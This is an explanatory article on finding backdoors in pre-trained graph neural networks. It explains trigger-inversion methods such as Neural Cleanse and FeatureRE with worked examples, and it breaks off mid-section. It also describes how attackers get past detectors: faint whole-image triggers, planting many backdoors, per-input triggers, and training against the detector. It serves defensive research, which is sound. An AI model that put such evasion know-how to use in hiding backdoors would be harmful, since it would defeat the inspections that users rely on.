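# Detecting backdoors in pre-trained graph neural networks by searching for shortcut patterns

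## What a backdoored graph network is and what an inspector can see

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that makes it give an answer an attacker chose in advance when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. On other inputs, the model works normally. The first backdoors that researchers planted, in 2017, were in image classifiers, where a small patch on a picture could change the label. Graph neural networks (GNNs) have the same weakness. Their input is a set of connected things, such as atoms joined by bonds or accounts linked by payments. In images, the best-known way to find a backdoor without knowing its trigger is to look for a shortcut, an abnormally small change that moves inputs of the other classes into one class. How well this search works on graphs depends on what a graph network computes and what the inspector has access to.

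### From a graph to an embedding

A graph consists of nodes joined by edges, and two matrices describe it. The adjacency matrix A records the topology. It has one row and one column per node, with a 1 where an edge joins two nodes and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node, which holds that node's properties, such as the element of an atom in a molecule.

A GNN turns A and X into embeddings, one vector per node, by repeating a single step in which each node gathers the vectors of its neighbours and merges them with its own. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, split the step into two functions. With z(v) for the embedding of node v, it reads:

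new z(v) = COMBINE( old z(v), AGGREGATE( old z(u) for every neighbour u of v ) )

At the start, z(v) is the node's row of X. Suppose three nodes are connected in a line, P–Q–R, and each has one number as its feature. In this example, AGGREGATE adds up the neighbours' numbers and COMBINE adds the node's own number to that total.

| Node | Row of A (P, Q, R) | Feature | After one round | After two rounds |
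|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| Q | 1, 0, 1 | 2 | 2 + 1 + 4 = 7 | 7 + 3 + 6 = 16 |
| R | 0, 1, 0 | 4 | 4 + 2 = 6 | 6 + 7 = 13 |

After one round, P's value includes information from only one other node, Q. After two rounds, it also includes R's 4, which reached P through Q. In general, a network with K rounds (K layers) carries information at most K edges. Real networks use vectors with many entries instead of single numbers, and they pass each total through weights set during training, but information flows as it does in the table.

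To make a prediction about a whole graph, the network uses a readout function to pool the node embeddings into one vector, often by adding or averaging them. With addition, the graph P–Q–R has the embedding 3 + 7 + 6 = 16 after one round. If an edge joins P to R, every node has the other two as neighbours, so all three values become 7 and the readout gives 21. The added edge changed the graph's embedding without changing any node's features, which is why a trigger can consist of topology alone.

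The choice of AGGREGATE limits what a network can distinguish. Xu and colleagues showed that a sum can preserve the full collection of neighbours, while a mean keeps only their proportions and a maximum ignores repeats. Under a maximum, one neighbour with the value 4 gives the same result as five of them. A change that leaves the embedding unchanged cannot act as a trigger, because the classifier receives only the embedding.

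### Classifying graphs and classifying nodes

In graph classification, each input is a separate graph with one label, such as whether a molecule is toxic. In node classification, the input is typically one large graph in which every node has a label, such as whether an account is fraudulent. *Graph Backdoor* (Xi, Pang and colleagues, 2020), an early study of attacks on GNNs, uses datasets of both kinds. Its toxicology set holds 10,315 molecules with about 19 atoms each, while its Bitcoin set is a single network of 5,664 transactions and 19,274 edges, in which each transaction is either legitimate or illicit.

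This difference matters to an inspector because a trigger in a molecule is attached to a dozen or two other atoms that also influence the model's single prediction, while a trigger in the Bitcoin network can affect predictions only for nodes within K edges of it.

### Borrowed encoders

Most users take a pre-trained encoder f, which maps a graph G to its embedding f(G), and add their own classifier h, so that the prediction is h(f(G)). The classifier is often a single layer. Users then train on labelled examples of their task, a step known as fine-tuning, and either adjust f and h together or train only h and leave f unchanged.

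The work is divided this way mainly because labels are scarce; in chemistry and biology, a single label may require a laboratory experiment. In *Strategies for Pre-training Graph Neural Networks*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2019) assembled 2 million molecular graphs and 395,000 biology graphs for pre-training. They then added linear classifiers to the pre-trained networks and fine-tuned the full models for tasks such as predicting toxicity. Their best method raised average ROC-AUC (the chance that the model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) by up to 9.4 percentage points over networks without pre-training, and fine-tuning converged orders of magnitude faster.

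Pre-training can also make results worse. When Hu and colleagues pre-trained only on labels of whole graphs, which seems a plausible method, their models did worse than models with no pre-training on 2 of 8 molecular datasets and 13 of 40 protein tasks. Good pre-training takes data and expertise, so most users have reason to download a model that someone else has pre-trained. *Graph Neural Backdoor*, a survey by Yang, Li and Li (2024), adds that outsiders can also gain control when owners hand the training itself to a cloud service.

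### The two conditions of a backdoor

Write f₀ for the honest encoder and f for the one the attacker releases. Let g be the trigger, m(G, g) the graph G with the trigger in it, and t the target class. Xi and colleagues define a successful backdoor by two equations, which should hold for any graph G in the task:

h( f( m(G, g) ) ) = t

h( f(G) ) = h( f₀(G) )

The first equation requires the backdoored system to assign every graph containing the trigger to the target class. The second requires it to classify clean graphs as the backdoor-free system f₀ would. Yang and colleagues instead require a correct answer on every clean input. The version with f₀ is more useful because systems without a backdoor also make mistakes, and a backdoored system that copies those mistakes is harder to distinguish from them.

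In these equations, g is one fixed pattern, called a universal trigger. Attackers can also generate a separate trigger for each graph, called an adaptive trigger, in which case g depends on G.

The user builds the classifier h, and the attacker doesn't need to see it. A backdoored encoder maps graphs containing the trigger close to genuine members of the target class in embedding space, so almost any simple classifier will assign them to that class. When Xi and colleagues replaced the usual final layer with naïve Bayes, random forest or gradient boosting, their attack still succeeded in 90% to 99.5% of trials. The backdoor is in the encoder, so building h carefully does not remove it.

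Both equations are ideals, and two metrics measure how closely a model meets them. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of trigger-carrying inputs that the model assigns to the target class. Clean accuracy is the share of trigger-free inputs it classifies correctly, which attackers want to keep close to that of the model without the backdoor. Both metrics are needed because a model that assigned every input to the target class t would have an ASR of 100% but be useless, and any user would notice.

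Xi and colleagues tested a publicly released encoder pre-trained on 456,000 molecules. They let the user fine-tune the encoder and classifier together on the toxicology task, where the clean system's accuracy was 94.1%. The backdoored version had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.4%, and its accuracy was only 0.1 percentage points lower. The attacker had 1% of the user's dataset, which is a real advantage, but the ASR was still 92.5% when the attacker had only 0.2%. Ordinary fine-tuning did not remove the backdoor, and a test on clean graphs would not have revealed it, because passing that test was one of the attacker's two optimisation goals.

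Clean accuracy is also a looser standard than the second equation, because two models can both be right 94% of the time and be wrong about different molecules. An inspector with a trustworthy f₀ could compare it with the suspect copy graph by graph, but then would not need the suspect copy.

For node classification, Xi and colleagues measured ASR on every unlabelled node within K edges of the trigger, and reached 89.7% on the Bitcoin network and 69.1% on a network of Facebook pages. In other work, the attacker attaches a trigger to particular victim nodes and ASR is measured only on those nodes, so percentages from the two designs are not comparable. ASR also doesn't measure how well a detector works, which depends on how many backdoored models it passes and how many clean ones it flags.

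### What the defender holds

Defences against backdoors differ first in what they assume the defender can access. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey of the image literature, sorts them partly by whether the defender can reach the training data or only a finished model. Most work on graphs assumes one of three situations.

A defender who has only the model and a few clean graphs can run any graph through the network, read the weights and embeddings, and compute how the output would respond to small changes in the input. Xi and colleagues gave their inspector 100 graphs from each of two classes. *No Matter What You Do* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduces a repair method called GCleaner and reports results with 1% of the clean data. Its defender is not told which graphs are tainted or what the target label is. *Fine-tuning is Not Fine* (2025)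 also assumes that the defender has a network from an untrustworthy third party and a little clean data to repair it with.

That is enough to search for a shortcut or look for oddities in the weights, but the defender has no example of the trigger. If a search finds nothing, the model may be clean, or the trigger may have a shape the search did not cover. If it finds a shortcut, the model has a weakness, but not necessarily one that someone planted. TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence community, ran into this problem across several kinds of model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes "natural Trojans", which are false shortcuts that models nobody has tampered with pick up from their training data, such as grass as a sign of cows. An attacker may be able to exploit these like planted ones.

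Many attacks add examples with triggers and false labels to a model's training data. *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (2026) assumes that the defender has such a training graph and trains a node classifier on it without knowing the victim nodes, the trigger nodes or the target label. In *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* (2026), the defender also doesn't know the type of attack, so the trigger may be a subgraph, a node or a change of features.

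This defender has a big advantage because the trigger is somewhere in the data, next to clean examples that make it stand out. After finding it, the defender can delete it and train again. But the US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that cleaning training data works best when the attacker controls a relatively large share of it and less well against stealthy attacks. NIST also cites a result by Khaddaj and colleagues that a backdoor cannot be distinguished from a natural feature of the data without some further assumption about the attack. Even a model trained on clean data can have a backdoor, because an attacker can alter the weights of a finished encoder, as in *Graph Backdoor*.

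Someone who operates the model can examine each graph as it arrives, before acting on the prediction. In an attack, that graph contains the trigger, which an inspector of an idle model never has. A typical check disturbs the input and observes the prediction. Reese and colleagues describe one for images, STRIP, which superimposes other images on the incoming one. The method relies on the assumption that a trigger overrides natural features and so keeps the prediction the same.

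An inspector can also use an explainer, which takes one prediction of a trained network and scores how much that prediction depended on particular nodes, edges or features. *GNNExplainer* (2019), a widely used example, returns a small subgraph and a small set of node features that matter most to the prediction.

This kind of operator cannot tell in advance whether the model has a backdoor. Even months without an alarm do not rule one out, because an attacker may not have used it yet. The operator must also judge every input, usually without a trigger-free copy of the same graph for comparison, and each false alarm delays a legitimate input.

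Someone who receives a pre-trained model can normally inspect it before use or screen its inputs afterwards, but cannot examine the training data, because the supplier does not share it. Reese and colleagues say TrojAI concentrated on finished models for this reason, since organisations get them from vendors and open repositories and know little or nothing about how they were made. This lack of access also means that the usual labels for defences fit poorly. Yang and colleagues call a defence white-box when the defender knows the architecture, the weights and the training process, but someone who downloads an encoder knows only the first two.

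The training data is sometimes available. Hu and colleagues published their pre-training datasets along with their code, so a cautious user could retrain the encoder from scratch. This would avoid a tampered copy but would require the computing that the download was meant to save. Users who outsource training still have the data they sent, but any poisoned examples would have been added at the service and would not appear in the user's copy.

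Most recipients therefore have only the model and a few clean graphs for judging whether the model is backdoored before they use it. According to NIST, most existing backdoor defenses were designed for image classifiers and for triggers with a fixed pattern.

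## Neural Cleanse and the search for shortcuts in image classifiers

Much of the work on image backdoors builds on or argues with *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, 2019). The paper turned the idea of a shortcut into a test that anyone with a trained classifier and some correctly labelled images can run. The test should show whether the model has a backdoor, which class it targets and roughly what the trigger looks like.

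### Why a backdoor shortens distances

A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one for each class. A tiny change tailored to one picture of a wolf can often push that picture into the dog region. A single change that pushes every picture of a wolf, bird or dolphin into the dog region normally has to be much larger, because it can't be tailored to any one picture.

A backdoor with "dog" as its target removes this difficulty. Every image now has a piece of the dog region nearby, which the trigger alone is enough to reach. Write δ(i) for the size of the smallest change that sends images of all other classes into class i, and |T| for the size of a trigger whose target is class t. Then

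δ(t) ≤ |T| ≪ δ(i) for every other class i

The first inequality holds almost by definition. The trigger is itself a change that sends every input to t, so the smallest such change cannot be larger than the trigger. The second inequality rests on the assumption that attackers keep triggers small to avoid notice, and much smaller than the changes needed to send every input to a clean class.

Clean models also have universal changes of this kind, so the method compares classes and treats a class as suspicious if it is far easier to reach than the rest.

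### Searching for the smallest mask

Neural Cleanse describes a possible trigger with two arrays. The pattern Δ holds a colour for every pixel. The mask m holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how far the pattern replaces the original image x. The stamped image is

(1 − m)·x + m·Δ

where the multiplication runs pixel by pixel. Where m is 0 the original pixel stays, and where m is 1 the pattern covers it completely. If a pixel has brightness 0.2, the pattern has 1.0 there and the mask has 0.5, the result is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.6.

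Attacks at the time used only masks of 0s and 1s. Wang and colleagues also allow values in between, so that the model's output changes gradually with m and gradient descent can be used to improve the trigger.

For a suspected target class t, the search looks for the m and Δ that minimise, over the clean images x,

ℓ( t, F( (1 − m)·x + m·Δ ) ) + λ·|m|

Here F is the whole image classifier and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which falls towards zero as the probability that F assigns to t for the stamped image approaches 1. The second term is the L1 size of the mask, the sum of its values, so a solid 4 × 4 square has size 16. λ sets the weight of the mask's size relative to the loss.

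With a very large λ, the best mask would be empty. The search therefore adjusts λ as it runs, so that the model still classifies more than 99% of the stamped clean images as t. The inspector repeats the search for every class to get one mask size per class. These sizes are comparable because each stamp causes roughly the same rate of misclassification.

### The outlier test

Neural Cleanse uses the median absolute deviation (MAD) to decide whether one of these sizes is abnormally small. The MAD is the median of the sizes' distances from their median. Multiplying it by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation when the data follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is the distance of its size from the median divided by this scaled MAD, and an index above 2 counts as an outlier.

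Suppose a model has ten classes and the search returns masks of size 90, 95, 97, 98, 100, 100, 102, 105, 110 and 20. In order of size, they give:

| Mask size | Distance from the median (99) | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79 | 15.2 |
| 90 | 9 | 1.7 |
| 95 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 97 | 2 | 0.4 |
| 98 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 102 | 3 | 0.6 |
| 105 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 110 | 11 | 2.1 |

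The median distance is 3.5, so the scaled deviation is 3.5 × 1.4826 ≈ 5.19, and the class with the mask of 20 has an index of 79 / 5.19 ≈ 15.2. The class at 110 also exceeds the threshold, but its large mask means it is unusually hard to reach, the opposite of a shortcut. The test therefore flags only classes with unusually small masks.

The mean and standard deviation would work less well here. The mask of 20 lowers the mean to 91.7 and raises the standard deviation to about 24, so it would lie only 2.9 standard deviations from the mean. One extreme value barely changes a median, which makes that value easier for an inspector to detect.

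The threshold of 2 is based more on convention than on a measured error rate. If mask sizes were normally distributed, about 2.3% of clean classes would be flagged by chance, or around 29 in a model with 1,283 classes. But mask sizes can't be negative and their distribution is skewed, so the actual number can be quite different.

### Results and running time

Wang and colleagues tested the method on six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. Four of the backdoored models recognised handwritten digits (MNIST), German traffic signs (GTSRB) and faces (YouTube Face and PubFig). They had learned the backdoor from poisoned training images, and their trigger was a white square covering roughly 1% of the picture. The other two, Trojan Square and Trojan Watermark, were face recognition models that other researchers had backdoored by tying the trigger to particular neurons. Their triggers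 covered 7% of the picture.

| Model | Classes | Size of planted trigger | Size of recovered trigger | Clean classes flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 0 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 0 |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 23 |
| PubFig | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 0 |
| Trojan Square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 1 |
| Trojan Watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 0 |

All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3 and all the clean models stayed below 2, so the test classified every model correctly. It was less precise at identifying the attacker's target class. In the YouTube Face model, it flagged the true target along with 23 classes the attacker had not targeted. Six backdoored models are also a small sample, and most of them had the kind of trigger the method searches for.

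The recovered triggers worked at least 97.5% of the time, even though some looked nothing like the originals. In the first four models, they appeared in the same place as the planted square and had a similar shape. In the two Trojan models, they appeared elsewhere in the image and were about a tenth of the original size. The search looks for the smallest trigger that sets off the backdoor, which may differ from the one the attacker used. Even a rough match can help repair a model. When Wang and colleagues briefly retrained the models on images that had the recovered trigger and correct labels, the original trigger's success rate fell below 7% in every model.

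The search takes longer for models with more classes. On one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, it took 14.6 seconds per class on the YouTube Face model, or 5.2 hours for all 1,283 classes. A full search of the larger Trojan models could take up to 17 days, at about nine minutes per class.

To save time, Wang and colleagues stopped the search once the ranking of classes by mask size had settled. They then completed it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and for 100 random classes as a comparison group. This cut the YouTube Face run to 1.3 hours and still found the target class, but it also wrongly flagged 9 other classes.

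### What the method assumes

Each part of the procedure depends on some fact about images or about attackers:

- Pixels vary continuously. Gradient descent needs half-strength pixels to make sense as steps on the way to a finished trigger.
- Positions are fixed. The same mask can go on every image because the bottom right corner is the bottom right corner in all of them.
- One trigger works on all inputs. The search looks for a single m and Δ, so an adaptive trigger is outside what it can represent.
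- The trigger is small compared with the change that clean classes need.
- The model has several classes and most of them are clean. Otherwise the median says little about what is normal, and with only two classes there is no majority to compare against.
- The inspector can afford a separate optimisation for each class.

Most items on this list may not hold for graphs. The first two are in doubt because an edge is either present or absent and nodes have no fixed order.

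The method also needs clean images. Wang and colleagues used the training set for their main results, but half of the test set was enough to tell the backdoored models from the clean ones in the same group.

### Large triggers and crowded models

Wang and colleagues tested several of these limits. In the traffic-sign model, they enlarged the white square from 4 × 4 pixels to 16 × 16, a quarter of the image. Beyond 14 × 14, the recovered mask was as large as those of the clean classes, so the test missed the backdoor. The largest detectable trigger depends on how hard the clean classes are to reach. For YouTube Face, which has many classes, the test detected triggers covering up to 39% of the image, compared with 18% for MNIST.

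A trigger can have a large L1 size and still be hard to see. A mask of 0.05 on every pixel of a 32 × 32 image is barely visible, yet its size is 51, over three times that of a solid 4 × 4 square. *Checkerboard* (2026) reports the results of Neural Cleanse on a faint trigger that covers the whole image. The anomaly index was 0.96 on one dataset and 1.12 on the other, so Neural Cleanse did not flag the model either time. *Pick your Poison* (2023) argues similarly that even a search that correctly reconstructs a trigger imitating natural reflections will not flag the model, because the trigger's L1 size is unremarkable.

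An attacker can also defeat the outlier test by planting many backdoors. If five of the ten masks in the worked example had size 20 and the rest were 100, 100, 102, 105 and 110, the median would be 60, the scaled deviation 59.3 and every index below 1. On the traffic-sign model, the test became unreliable once more than 8 of the 43 classes had backdoors. The searches still found a smaller mask for every infected class than for any clean one, so a person looking at the sizes could have spotted the infected classes.

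Several triggers with the same target are less of a problem. When Wang and colleagues planted nine such triggers, a single search found one, but three rounds of searching and repairing brought the success rate of all nine below 5%.

Some backdoors act only on images from particular source classes. The inspector has to search each pair of source and target classes separately to find them, which multiplies the computation by the number of classes. Wang and colleagues found one such backdoor in a digit recogniser this way.

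### Triggers without a fixed pattern

The assumption that the trigger is one fixed pattern is harder to repair. An attacker can use a photographic filter or a slight warping of the image as the trigger, or generate a different pattern for each picture. Such a trigger may alter nearly every pixel, and no single pair (m, Δ) describes it.

In *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) measured how much this matters. For each type of trigger, they trained 20 backdoored and 20 clean classifiers on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. K-Arm, a faster successor of Neural Cleanse, detected all 20 backdoored models with fixed-patch triggers, but only 9 with warping triggers, 2 with triggers generated for each input, and none with filter triggers.

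Their own method, FeatureRE, moves the search from pixels to the activations inside the network. They had noticed that trigger-carrying images, however different they look, set a small group of internal neurons to similar values, and that the model then predicts the target class almost regardless of what the other neurons do. So in place of a fixed stamp, FeatureRE trains a small image-to-image network that alters each picture in its own way, and at the same time looks for a mask over the internal neurons. Three constraints keep the search from finding trivial answers:

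1. The altered picture must stay close to the original.
2. The masked neurons must take nearly the same values for all altered pictures.
3. The mask may cover no more than about 5% of the neurons.

FeatureRE flags a model as backdoored if the trigger it reconstructs sends more than 80% of images to the target class. It doesn't need an outlier test across classes, and it worked with 10 clean images per class.

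FeatureRE found 18 of the 20 models with filters, 18 with warping and 19 with per-input triggers, and wrongly flagged one of the 20 clean models in each test. Its detection accuracy dropped from 98% to 65% against an attacker who knew the method and trained the model to avoid the telltale pattern among its neurons. This training also lowered the model's accuracy on clean inputs from 94% to 87%, which a user who knew what accuracy to expect might well have noticed.

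UNICORN, a later method, searches for the trigger and a transformation of the image together, so it can find patterns that are spread across many pixels but compact in another representation, such as the image's frequencies. Its inventors reported 95% detection accuracy when 5% of the training data was poisoned with a simple patch. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) repeated the test with 0.1% poisoned and found 54% accuracy. The accuracy of BTI-DBF, another recent inversion method, fell from 100% to 72%. Both also produced many more false alarms than the paper's own detectors. Accuracy probably fell because fewer poisoned examples leave a weaker shortcut. Attackers have good reason to poison as little data as possible.

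### Shortcuts that nobody planted

The opposite error is to flag a clean model. In *Pick your Poison*, Neural Cleanse recovered a nearly perfect trigger for "airplane", a class that nobody had poisoned. The recovered pattern looked like an airplane, so classifying images with it pasted on as "airplane" was arguably correct.

Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a filter that TrojAI's researchers built because they met this problem often. When a scanner finds a trigger that makes a classifier label images of class V as class T, Ex-Ray identifies the internal neurons that distinguish genuine images of V from genuine images of T. If the trigger acts on largely the same neurons, it consists of ordinary features of T, and Ex-Ray dismisses it. Adding Ex-Ray improved the accuracy of Neural Cleanse by 25%, and that of another early scanner, ABS, by 17% to 41%.

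*CLIP-Inspector* (2026) compares classes by how often the best change found by its search succeeds, rather than by the size of that change. It inspects versions of CLIP, a model that matches images to text, that have been adapted to a particular set of classes. The search may change each pixel by at most 4/255 of its range. The success rate is typically high for backdoored classes and close to zero for clean ones. The limit on each pixel also suits faint triggers that cover the whole image, which an L1 penalty works against.

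### Image-model inspection in 2025 and 2026

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in TrojAI's competitive rounds, where an outside team ran the detectors on models that the competitors had not seen. In four rounds on image classifiers in 2020 and 2021, Purdue University's inversion methods had a ROC-AUC of 0.90 to 0.92 for ranking backdoored models above clean ones. A team from Indiana University also used inversion but scored 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the same rounds, so the results depend heavily on the details of the search.

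Speed has improved unevenly. K-Arm keeps returning to whichever class looks most promising, judging by how small its mask is and how fast it is shrinking, instead of finishing each class in turn. This cuts scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS. For models that locate objects in a picture, where the trigger can affect any of many boxes, Neural Cleanse and ABS needed about 50 hours per model, while TrojAI's limit is ten minutes. A scanner built for these models took a few hundred seconds.

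Newer detectors also struggle with triggers outside the family they search. DeBackdoor (2025) tries out triggers from a set of templates and needs only the model's outputs. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites near-perfect results for DeBackdoor. But when DeBackdoor was tested on the faint whole-image trigger in *Checkerboard*, its best reconstruction for the true target class succeeded 7% of the time on one dataset and 0.6% on the other. It raises an alarm at 90%. *Lie Detector* (2025) found that six earlier detectors, including Neural Cleanse, did not consistently catch invisible triggers that differ from image to image.

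Even a better search may miss some backdoors. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) argues that some backdoored models cannot be reliably told apart from clean ones if a certain computational problem is as hard as it seems.

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors without searching for the trigger, using only the weights of the classifier's final layer. That layer multiplies an image's embedding by a vector of weights for each class and adds a constant, and the classifier picks the class with the highest total. For a trigger to override the true class every time, training has to enlarge the target class's weights, align them more closely with the change that the trigger makes in the embedding, or raise the class's constant. Which of these happens depends on the architecture and the attack, so the paper's scanner, DFBScanner,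 combines several measures of how unusual each class's parameters are.

On a benchmark of more than 5,000 backdoored image classifiers, DFBScanner detected 97.17% and wrongly flagged 0.95% of clean models. None of the earlier methods that Yu and colleagues compared it with detected more than about 64%. DFBScanner needed no images and took about a millisecond per model, whereas Neural Cleanse, according to Yu and colleagues, takes more than 8 days for a model with 250 classes.

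The inventors measured these figures on their own benchmark, and methods that read weights had more mixed results in TrojAI. Reese and colleagues found that such methods worked best on small models when clean models were available for comparison, and that the traces of a backdoor became statistically insignificant in large, complex networks. The scanner also needs a final classification layer, which a pre-trained encoder lacks until the user adds one.

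## Why discrete graphs make the search harder, worked on a molecule classifier

Suppose an inspector has downloaded a graph encoder, added a classifier that labels molecules as toxic or harmless, and wants to search the combined model with Neural Cleanse. The inspector has 100 molecules of each class from the toxicology set described earlier, with about 19 atoms and 19 bonds each. A trigger in a molecule is a small group of atoms with particular bonds between them, the counterpart of a patch in an image. By default, Xi and colleagues used three-node triggers when classifying whole graphs and six-node triggers in large single networks.

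### Few shapes, many places

Three nodes form three pairs, and each pair either has an edge or does not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to wire them. Several of these are the same shape with the nodes in a different order, so there are only four distinct shapes: no edges, one edge, a chain and a triangle. Six nodes form 15 pairs, which gives 32,768 wirings but only 156 shapes.

An inspector looking for a universal three-atom trigger has to find just one of four shapes. Three of them, the chain, the single bond with a separate atom, and the three unconnected atoms, occur in almost every molecule, so a model that reacted to them would misclassify clean inputs too. That leaves the triangle, a fairly rare ring of three atoms, unless the trigger also specifies the elements. With ten possible elements for each atom, the four shapes become 1,540 different patterns, which is still few enough for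 a computer to check.

The number of options grows when the inspector has to decide where in each molecule the pattern goes. A molecule of 19 atoms contains 19 × 18 × 17 / 6 = 969 groups of three atoms, and each group has 8 possible wirings, which gives 7,752 options. Some options produce the same graph, because a change to a single bond counts once for every group that includes both its atoms. There are 4,048 different graphs, including the original molecule.

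Xi and colleagues also attacked classifiers of Android apps. Each graph shows which functions in an app call which others, and the average graph has about 5,736 nodes. The table lists these calls as undirected edges.

| | Trigger of 3 nodes | Trigger of 6 nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Wirings of the trigger | 8 | 32,768 |
| Different shapes | 4 | 156 |
| Groups of that size in a 19-atom molecule | 969 | 27,132 |
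| Rewiring options in the molecule | 7,752 | 8.9 × 10⁸ |
| Groups of that size in the call graph | 3.1 × 10¹⁰ | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| Rewiring options in the call graph | 2.5 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |

Most of the difficulty is therefore in placing the trigger. Some attacks, including the one by Xi and colleagues, insert the trigger in place of the part of the graph that most resembles it. To imitate this, an inspector has to find that part in every graph for every candidate trigger.

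The exact version of this task, deciding whether a graph contains a given pattern, is called subgraph isomorphism and is NP-hard. For example, if the pattern is k nodes that are all joined to each other, the task is to find k mutually connected nodes in the graph, and no known method stays fast as both k and the graph grow. Xi and colleagues adapted VF2, a standard algorithm that matches the pattern's nodes to the graph's nodes one at a time. The search backtracks as soon as a partial match is worse than the best complete match so far.

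NP-hardness concerns how matching time grows with pattern size, so it matters little for a three-atom trigger. Trying every assignment of three pattern nodes to 19 atoms takes 19 × 18 × 17 = 5,814 checks. Without pruning, a six-node pattern takes about 19.5 million checks in the molecule and 3.6 × 10²² in the call graph. Matching is a small part of the computation needed to inspect the toxicity classifier, but it could be the largest part for a malware detector.

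Image inspectors avoid the placement problem because pixels have fixed positions. A graph's nodes have numbers only because a file has to list them in some order. One file may list the chain P–Q–R as P, Q, R and another as Q, P, R. A GNN computes the same graph embedding from both, since it can add up neighbours in any order. But a mask that adds an edge between rows 1 and 3 joins P to R in the first file. In the second, those rows are Q and R, which already have an edge.

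The inspector therefore needs a rule for choosing atoms in each molecule. Zhang and colleagues argue that trigger recovery for images does not carry over directly to graphs, partly because a trigger's position strongly affects the embedding.

### Searching between the zeros and ones

Gradient descent requires the slope of the loss with respect to each part of the input, but a bond is either present or absent, so the loss has no slope with respect to it. The usual remedy is continuous relaxation, which gives every possible edge a weight between 0 and 1 during the search. The network multiplies each neighbour's features by the weight of the connecting edge, then adds up the results. At the end, the inspector rounds each weight to 0 or 1.

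Rounding can destroy the trigger. Suppose the backdoor depends on one node that fires when its neighbours' features add up to more than 1.5. Four neighbours are available, each with feature 1. One edge gives a sum of 1, which is too little, and two edges give 2. The smallest real trigger therefore has two edges. A relaxed search could end with either of these solutions:

| Edge weights | Sum | L1 size | After rounding | Does the node fire? |
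|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | No edges, sum 0 | No |
| 0.8, 0.8, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 | Two edges, sum 2 | Yes |

Both solutions have the same loss and size, so the Neural Cleanse objective does not distinguish them. If all four edge weights start equal, the objective has the same slope for each, so the weights move together and the search ends at the useless solution. Rounding weights up from 0.3 instead of 0.5 would give a trigger that works, but it would have four edges, twice the true size.

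The size is also wrong before rounding, because the relaxed search can shrink the weights until they sum to barely more than 1.5, while no real trigger is smaller than 2. This gap may be larger for one class than for another, which is a problem for a test that compares classes by size.

*PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of the same failure in a language model whose backdoor trigger was the word "immensity". A search over embeddings, the vectors that represent words inside the model, found one that changed the classification of all 20 test sentences. The word closest to that vector was "lankan", which worked only 25% of the time.

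Rounding during the search can reduce the problem. With a straight-through estimator, the forward pass uses the rounded edges, so it always computes the loss on a real graph. The backward pass skips the rounding and applies the slope to the underlying weights. GCleaner, the repair method by Zhang and colleagues, handles the edges of its recovered triggers this way.

Suppose the four weights in the example start at 0.45, 0.42, 0.35 and 0.30, and the loss has a slope because it changes gradually around the threshold. All four weights round to 0, so the node does not fire, and the search follows the slope by raising them equally. After an increase of 0.1, the two largest have passed 0.5 and round to 1. The node now has two edges and fires, so the search has found the true minimum.

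If the four weights started equal, they would instead all cross 0.5 in the same step and give four edges, and the size penalty would later push them all back below 0.5 together. The method's result therefore depends on the starting weights. Its slope is also only approximate, because the backward pass ignores the rounding.

Gumbel-softmax sampling treats each weight as the probability that an edge exists and draws random graphs from these probabilities. For each edge, it adds random noise to a score for "present" and a score for "absent", divides both by a temperature, and converts them into two shares that add up to 1. The share for "present" is the edge's value. For an edge with probability 0.4, the "present" score starts 0.41 below the "absent" score. If the noise raises "present" by 1.0 relative to "absent", the edge's value is 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.997 at temperature 0.1. A low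 temperature gives values close to those of real edges and keeps a slope, but the slope becomes very uneven.

Sampling does separate the two solutions in the table. When four edges each exist with probability 0.4, at least two exist in 52% of draws, whereas two edges with probability 0.8 each both exist in 64%. The average number of edges is 1.6 in both cases, but the second solution fires more often, so its average loss is lower. Sampling also makes the search noisier, so it usually needs more steps.

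### What counts as a small change

The size of an image trigger is measured in pixels, but a graph trigger might add a bond, replace a carbon atom with nitrogen and shift an atom's electric charge by 0.3. These changes have no common unit.

The measured size of a change also depends on the encoding. Many feature matrices have one column per element and put a 1 in the column for the atom's element. Replacing an atom with one of a different element then changes two entries and has an L1 size of 2. If a single column holds the atomic number instead, going from carbon (6) to nitrogen (7) has size 1, and going from carbon to chlorine (17) has size 11. A bond appears twice in the adjacency matrix, once in each atom's row, so adding one has size 1 or 2 depending on whether the inspector counts both entries.

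To get a single number, the inspector has to choose weights:

size = a × (edges changed) + b × (atoms replaced) + c × (total change in real-valued features)

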